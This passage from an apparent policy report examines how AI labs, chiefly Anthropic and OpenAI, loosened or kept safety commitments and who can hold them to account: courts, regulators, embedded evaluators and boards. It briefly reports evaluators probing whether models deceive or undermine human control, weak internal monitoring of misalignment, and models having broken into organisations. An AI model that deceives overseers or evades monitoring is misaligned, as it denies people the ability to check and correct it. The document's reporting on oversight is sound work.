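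A lab might conclude from this case that it should keep its restrictions but stop talking about them. According to Lin, the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's two restrictions for two years and punished the company when it defended them in public. But restrictions that nobody hears about don't attract customers, and outsiders would not notice if the lab later dropped them.

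## Which safety commitments held and which were loosened

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the company had committed not to train or release a dangerous model unless it had safeguards to match. Hegseth delivered his ultimatum the same day. Two days later Anthropic refused, at the risk of billions of dollars, to give up two limits on how the military could use Claude.

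### What the old policy promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, required stronger safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. Level 3 required blocking persistent attempts at misuse and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by criminals.

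If Level 3 wasn't ready in time, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection, choosing whichever disrupted customers least. If those measures weren't enough, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

The promise was weaker than it sounded, partly because Anthropic never defined Level 4, which the next thresholds would have required. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund trace this exception to 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened it in the second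 version of the policy.

Many people nevertheless thought the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. The misunderstanding was useful to the company. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* describes the promise as a big part of Anthropic's pitch to businesses and consumers.

Anthropic had already dropped or weakened some narrower promises. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to work out the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that Level 3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the weights. It argued that the dangers Level 3 addressed didn't depend on such people. That is plausible, but the change made the security standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied Level 3.

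### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as Level 3 against chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and grade its own progress on those goals. Security that could keep a foreign government from stealing model weights is now a recommendation for the industry.

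Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two cases, which an appendix sets out. Both involve models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is gone.
- If all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will wait until it has done at least as well.

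Neither case applies if Anthropic is level with a single careless rival. That is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, and it is the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, since several labs are close together at the frontier.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing". It would be very hard to prove that it had failed to consider this. The July update also narrowed a promise first made in February, that all staff with regular clearance would see the unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic now guarantees this to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

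### Anthropic's reasons

When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that thresholds had turned out to be much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are already available by the time such studies finish.

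Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. The US government prioritised competitiveness and growth instead. The highest safety levels also began to look impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The company could have made the levels it had not yet defined easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

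The argument behind all this is that if a careful lab pauses while others continue, the least careful labs will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, CNN).

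Williams and Freund describe a further problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing that threshold would have required only a written safety case and security that Anthropic already had. The costly requirements applied at the next threshold, which the company would have had to judge in the same subjective way.

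### The critics

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it on closer reading. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody expects the company to keep, and they note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They still have serious worries. A real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger was grave, and a report in which it calls the risk too high but justifies the release would not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some may now feel free to weaken theirs. Anthropic could also have made promises that were easy to keep and didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, but it didn't.

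In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz sees the revision as a matter of trust because Anthropic had gone back on earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. This objection holds even if the new policy is better. If a company withdraws a promise once keeping it looks unwise, outsiders can rely on its other promises only as far as they expect the company to keep wanting to honor them.

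Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks there was less to lose, because Anthropic's policy always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as chatbots' errors. Khlaaf believes the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used in its marketing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace pushes companies to loosen them further.

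In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led a public attack on Anthropic, which it announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI even as the company warns that such AI could escape human control. It says the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement appeared on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

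The signatories object to Anthropic's description of itself but agree on little else. They include Nate Soares, whose institute warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. The statement claims that Anthropic alone presents itself as a safety company, not that it is more dangerous than its rivals. Some signatories work for companies with a stake in the AI market. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists one of them, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, among the prominent names.

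Anthropic did weaken its pledges, as charged. "Quietly" unfairly describes the February revision, which the company announced and explained at length, but it fits the change to the rules on insiders better. The conclusion that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" needs more support than the revision gives, because dropping a promise about future models doesn't make the current ones less safe. Investors who bought the shares seem not to have minded, since the price rose 17% on the first day.

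### Did the Pentagon cause the revision?

No public evidence shows that the ultimatum caused the revision, though the timing made many people suspect it did. A source told CNN that the two were "separate and unrelated", and Gizmodo notes that Anthropic said much the same to *The Wall Street Journal*. These denials are weak evidence, because companies tend to say such things whether or not they are true.

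The history of the revision is better evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he started well before the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions in autumn 2025. The new policy, roadmap and first Risk Report almost certainly took more than an afternoon to write. The revision also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the scaling policy did not cover.

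An indirect link is still possible, because Anthropic gave an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for the rewrite, and the officials who threatened the company were part of that climate. Anthropic may also have picked the date knowing that other news would dominate the week, but no published evidence confirms or rules this out.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment during its dispute with the Pentagon, which makes it harder to tell how customers reacted to the change. Its revenue rose by about 144% in the next full quarter, so there was no visible penalty. But the dispute was also winning the company admirers, which may have offset any trust it lost by dropping the pause.

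### How other companies left themselves a way out

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy, OpenAI revised its counterpart, the Preparedness Framework. In the new version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A footnote in Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since 2024, but OpenAI's drew more criticism, perhaps because it was easier to find.

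These exceptions can reinforce each other. If two labs may each relax their safeguards when the other does, a small lapse by one allows the other to follow, and the first can then cite the second's lapse to justify relaxing further. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the careless rival limits this only if someone can compare the two companies' safeguards.

In 2018, after employees protested its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the list in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

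According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon are what remains of a much longer list of restrictions.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

These cases were newsworthy, so they may not be typical. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed eight promises to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

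The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that includes Anthropic, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have earned about eight of the 15 points available between them, so they documented only about half of what they had promised.

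A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A company may protect its model weights well but say nothing for fear of helping thieves, and some signatories mostly don't develop models. But the low score fits the expectation that companies neglect, or at least don't document, promises that outsiders can't check. By contrast, at least one company had a perfect score on six of the eight promises.

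### From promises to offers

Since September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have talked less about what their own companies will do and more about what all the labs should do together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a general slowdown. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus a month later commits the company to admitting outside evaluators unilaterally but says the other measures must apply across the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety.

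On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

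Such limits require a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gave two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

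Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The last point is serious because a lab can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a model could become more dangerous while staying under the limit.

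Anthropic gave up little by releasing the figures, but the release gives other labs something to check and copy. The larger offers cost a lab nothing until everyone else accepts. If a slowdown would cost a lab $10 billion and five rivals must all agree to it, each with an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the offer's expected cost is $3.3 billion. If one of the five is only 5% likely to agree, the chance falls to about 2% and the expected cost to $0.2 billion. A lab can therefore make a very generous offer at little expected cost if it knows that one rival will refuse.

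Each lab that joins makes the bargain more attractive to the rest, while each refusal gives the others an excuse to stay out. Unlike a unilateral pause, a conditional offer gives rivals a reason to join. The offer becomes a serious commitment once the labs agree on who must take part, what they will measure and who will check.

### What the promises that held have in common

| Commitment | Cost of keeping it | How clear a breach would be | Who would notice | Outcome |
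|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall short | Possibly its place at the frontier | Unclear, since Anthropic judges its own thresholds | Staff, perhaps outside reviewers | Dropped, February 2026 |
| Anthropic: Level 3 safeguards against biological weapons | Computing, security staff and wrongly blocked requests | Fairly clear for misuse, unclear for theft | Outside testers, for misuse | Kept, with narrower security rules |
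| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | At most $100 million a year, then billions under threat | Very clear, since the terms are in a contract | The Pentagon, the press, staff and customers | Kept |
| Google: no weapons | Military contracts | Clear | Staff and the press | Dropped, February 2025 |
| OpenAI: full safeguards whatever rivals do | Sales lost to less careful rivals | Unclear | Mostly OpenAI, which promises to announce any change | Exception added, April 2025 |
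| Sixteen companies: protect model weights | Security spending | Unclear, since the wording is vague | Hardly anyone | Average score of 17% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: slow down if others do | Nothing until others join, then very large | Depends on a measure the labs haven't agreed on | Rivals | Untested |

One hypothesis is that companies keep narrow, visible prohibitions but drop open-ended promises to slow down. Anthropic's behaviour in the last week of February fits this well. If the company had signed the Pentagon's terms, everyone would have known within hours, but it could have argued for years about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its ban on selling to Chinese-owned companies, another narrow rule, has also lasted.

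Google dropped its weapons pledge even though it was narrow, famous and easy to check, and other labs dropped their military bans too. Anthropic's rule on keeping customers' data was also clear, but the company relaxed it when customers objected. Anthropic had already conceded most of its other restrictions, so looking only at the two that survived makes narrow prohibitions seem more durable than they are.

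Timing may explain the difference better. Google chose when to act, gave its reasons in a blog post and faced a few days of criticism. Anthropic would have been giving in to a public threat with a deadline, in front of customers and staff who had just heard its chief executive explain why the limits mattered. Companies seem to find a visible prohibition much harder to abandon while the public is paying attention.

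Keeping the promise to pause might have lost Anthropic its position in the industry, which was worth far more than the Pentagon contract, so the promise may have failed simply because it required the largest sacrifice. Labs still seem willing to delay when they judge it wise, but not to promise in advance that they will. Anthropic held back Mythos for two months, and OpenAI paused some of its training in August.

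Anthropic says the pause was badly designed, and considerable evidence supports this. The company never defined the safeguards that would have ended a pause at the higher levels, and it has had to revise its threshold for automated research twice since February, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It kept Level 3, which was specific and achievable, even though it was expensive. By April Anthropic had also met two of the goals in its new roadmap.

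But bad design can't explain why the changes so often weakened Anthropic's commitments. If Anthropic had wanted only a clearer promise, it could have made the vague pause precise, but it substituted a promise that applies only when it is far ahead or when its rivals are already safe. Bad design and competitive pressure also overlap as explanations, because nobody can say in advance how long an open-ended pause will last or what it will cost. That uncertainty is a design flaw, and it also gives a company under competitive pressure a reason to abandon the pause.

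A precise and costly promise would help separate these explanations. For example, a lab could promise to hold back for 90 days any model that failed a named test run by an outside body, whatever its rivals did. If labs kept such promises under pressure, poor design would look like the main reason other commitments were loosened. None of the commitments in the table takes this form, possibly because a 90-day delay could use up half of the roughly six months in which a model sells best.

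## Who can hold a company to its safety claims

A promise to delay a dangerous model restrains a lab only if somebody can notice when the lab breaks it and punish the breach. Customers are badly placed to do this because they see little of how a lab protects anyone else. Courts, regulators, outside evaluators, directors and employees can each help, but few can both find a breach and punish it.

### Vague praise and checkable claims

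American courts treat a safety claim differently depending on whether anyone could prove it false. They call vague praise like "We care deeply about safety" puffery, and assume that no reasonable person relies on it. Amodei's remark at the Nasdaq about an obsession with safety is almost certainly puffery too. But "We tested this model for bioweapons risk before release" is a statement of fact, and a company that said it after skipping the test could be liable.

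The Federal Trade Commission enforces the main federal law against deceptive advertising. It has to show that a claim would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, of overstating how well the scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects. Evolv settled and had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The same year, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its software for summarising patient records had a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

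Both cases were about whether a product worked for its buyer, and both companies had made claims that someone could test. A regulator would find it much harder to test a lab's claim that it takes catastrophic risk more seriously than its rivals do. A bank that bought Claude because of that claim would also struggle to show that it had lost anything.

Investors can sue over a company's safety claims even when the people hurt were not investors. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia in 2010, shareholders sued because the company had presented itself as a leader in safety and had published low injury rates. A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, which later settled for $265 million. The published rates helped the shareholders because lawyers could compare them with the real ones. By contrast, in a 2019 case against the insurer Cigna, a federal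 appeals court rejected investors' claims that relied on general statements about integrity and compliance.

Anthropic took on the strictest form of this liability when it sold shares in November. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material falsehood in its prospectus without proving that anyone lied. They can recover at most the fall from the offer price. If a scandal exposed such a falsehood and Anthropic's shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $60, the claims on all 980 million shares could reach about $22.5 billion, minus any part of the fall that the company could attribute to other causes. In early December the shares stood at about $120, so they would have to fall by almost a third before those buyers could claim anything under this rule. Other securities laws cover later losses, but investors have to prove that the company misled them knowingly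 or recklessly.

Much of what a lab publishes about risk is opinion, which courts treat more leniently than statements of fact. Anthropic's judgement that its models pose a low risk can't be false the way a misreported test result can. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an opinion in a prospectus can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached it. A lab that tells the public less than it tells its own staff therefore takes some legal risk, though only if outsiders find out.

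### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses third-party safety. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using a very large amount of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

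SB 53 lets California enforce a company's published safety policy. But a company may rewrite that policy at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because it holds a company only to its current policy, even if an earlier one won it customers.

A company that writes its own rules also gains from leaving them ambiguous. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and conceded that the wording was unclear.

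Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The EU AI Act allows larger fines. Providers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them for inadequate precautions or for giving it misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

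However, regulators can know about a failure that customers never hear of. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. A confidential report can lead to a fine, but the company can't lose customers over it unless somebody publishes it.

### Warnings that protect the company

Risk factors tell investors what could go wrong and make it harder for them to sue when it does. A shareholder who bought after reading that Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe can't easily argue later that the company hid that risk, so lawyers have a reason to list every risk they can. Congress gave public companies extra protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but excluded initial public offerings. For its prospectus, Anthropic therefore has to rely on a similar but less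 certain rule that judges developed.

Warning investors that something might happen doesn't protect a company if it already has. Courts have let investors sue over such warnings, including in cases against Alphabet and Facebook about data that outsiders could reach or had already misused. Anthropic's models had broken into four organisations before the company filed its prospectus, but it had already disclosed the break-ins, which makes such a claim hard to bring.

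In September, before the prospectus appeared, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that the company's lawyers would give every future plaintiff a signed admission if they described the danger as bluntly as Anthropic's staff did. But playing it down, the article said, would contradict Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science and had just put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. State of AI expected the lawyers to present the danger as regulatory, reputational and liability risks.

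That prediction was about half right. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), but the rest of it is mostly about harm to the business. This is because securities law requires companies to disclose material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares.

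### Which harms reach the filings

The largest study of how this works in practice matched AI incidents with what companies had told their investors. Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. They had two of Anthropic's Claude models sort the incidents and the warnings into 24 kinds of risk, and checked samples by hand. The company had filed reports both before and after the incident in 1,901 cases. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company warned of that kind of risk either beforehand or in its next filing.

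| Kind of incident | Share disclosed |
|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 50% |
| System failures (errors, unreliable behaviour, security holes) | 67% |
| Harms to society (disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to public information, concentration of power) | 2% |

Companies warned beforehand of 1% of the harms to society. When the researchers shuffled the kinds of risk among each company's incidents, the figure expected by chance was 29%, so the gap isn't explained by which companies had which incidents. Companies have become better at disclosing system failures, leaving out 61% in 2016–19 and 19% in 2024–26, but they still left out 96% of harms to society after the start of 2024.

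Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose a harm in their filings when it could cost them money. A person whose data leaks can sue, but no particular person can sue over damage to public debate. Anthropic's investors would therefore expect to hear about weak data security, which is a matter of customer safety, long before diffuse harm to strangers.

But third-party safety also includes cyberattacks and weapons, which were among the best-disclosed risks in the study, with well over half of such incidents covered. Frontier labs worry most about this kind of misuse, and companies evidently expect it to hurt their business. Outside pressure can also bring other harms into the filings. Companies failed to disclose 85% of incidents involving discrimination or toxic content towards social groups before 2024, but only 3% since. The change came after ChatGPT's release and around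 the time new European rules took effect, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

The matching was generous, because a general sentence about unreliable AI counted as a warning of a specific accident. When a harm occurred that a company had already warned about, the company left the warning unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unspecific edits in another 44%. British annual reports are no more informative. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to read 9,821 of them and found that 41.2% of those from 2025 mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% described a specific danger along with concrete steps to control it. Seven reports in the whole collection, which starts in 2020, acknowledged that AI had caused harm.

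Neither study covers Anthropic or OpenAI, which had no listed shares at the time. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the American sample except Alphabet. Anthropic will now have to file regular reports, so researchers can soon test whether a company that markets itself as careful tells investors more. Such disclosure might improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research that found fewer injuries at US mines after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings. However, the mine operators had to report numbers, while AI companies mostly describe possible risks.

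### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators can look for problems that a company has no duty to disclose. Until recently, they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A lab may also use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it, and much of the danger depends on how the lab monitors the model rather than on the model itself.

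In September 2026, Amodei promised METR, the nonprofit evaluation group, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the terms in October. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes, but it can require METR to cut material in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may disclose the cuts and say whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks.

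METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report came out under older and stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have cut parts of the review or blocked it, but did neither. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

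This is a serious finding for a company that markets itself as careful, because it implies that the low risk will not last as the models improve. Anthropic let METR publish it six days before filing its prospectus. If the listing gave the company a reason to withhold bad news, the company didn't act on it here.

A second project had more inside access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing some fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. The exact figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending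 on the analysis, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model apply to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in its private report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). There it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning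 threshold.

A regulator could not easily call the public statement false, since 1.97 is less than two. But it reassured readers more than the private numbers justified, and without METR nobody outside the company would have known. Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic cut most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For that project, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. In October it announced narrower categories of removable material, which should allow METR's later reports to include more, although the category for details of how models are built could still cover a good deal.

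OpenAI followed with a smaller programme. Altman had pledged in September to give evaluators the same employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

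Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that its models try to undermine human control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly is essential. Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

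MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it falls short, but welcomed OpenAI voluntarily admitting credible evaluators. This looks like a weaker form of the race to the top, since OpenAI copied Anthropic's idea within weeks but gave outsiders less access.

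### Can an invited examiner be independent?

Soon after Amodei made the offer, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

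Money is less of a problem than in ordinary auditing, where the company pays the auditor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, only free use of the models. The blunt October review also suggests that friendship has not made METR timid. Anthropic was in early talks that month to add Hugging Face as an evaluator. Thomas Wolf, a leading figure at Hugging Face, later signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

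The complaint about authority is harder to answer. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank can't end the examination. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. But Anthropic would have to do so publicly, after voluntarily promising access and presenting it as a model for the industry. That would hurt its business because of its reputation for safety, and this is one of the clearer ways commercial dependence supports a check. The protection is weakest when METR has found something so damaging that ending the arrangement would do Anthropic less harm than letting METR publish.

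### Who could stop a release

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a chief executive who has promised customers a new model and reserved the computers to run it. The safety team wants more testing, but a delay would miss the quarter's revenue target. Only people inside the company can decide whether to delay the release, though evaluators can advise them.

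At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the scaling policy decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead. A board committee helps oversee safety. The risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of outsiders that elects most of the directors, only when the case for release relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the danger. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible because Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply when it is level with a careless rival, which is when its managers would be tempted to use this argument. But the managers write the report, so they have considerable influence over whether it appears to rely on the argument.

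Besides its approval rights, the trust has the right to elect most of the board, which Lichtenberg notes never expires. Directors can replace a chief executive who ignores them, so the trust could in principle force a change of course. Four of the trust's five seats are filled. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

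None of the trustees has built a career on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have nothing to gain financially from a release, but they depend on the company, or on evaluators such as METR, to tell them when a release is dangerous. Replacing directors is also a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

The seven founders hold the other large block of power. The share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters also elects the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.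 The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which gives them less personal reason to put revenue first, but a founder who plans to give a lot to charity still benefits from a high share price.

Outside shareholders have little power to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. Sharma reports that an investor or group can sue over a breach only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keeps them throughout the case. At Anthropic's current value, a stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars.

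Delaware law lets holders of at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. But a breach is hard to prove, because courts uphold a decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest unless no sensible person would have approved it. The people affected can't sue under these rules, because the directors owe them no enforceable duty. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can give up revenue to protect people outside the company, but those people can't use these rules to make them do so.

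Sharma proposes that boards say in advance who can order a pause and who can override it, and work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. A company that would run short of money during such a delay can't really pause, even if its charter allows it. Anthropic should be able to afford one, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion even before the share sale.

### Staff who speak up

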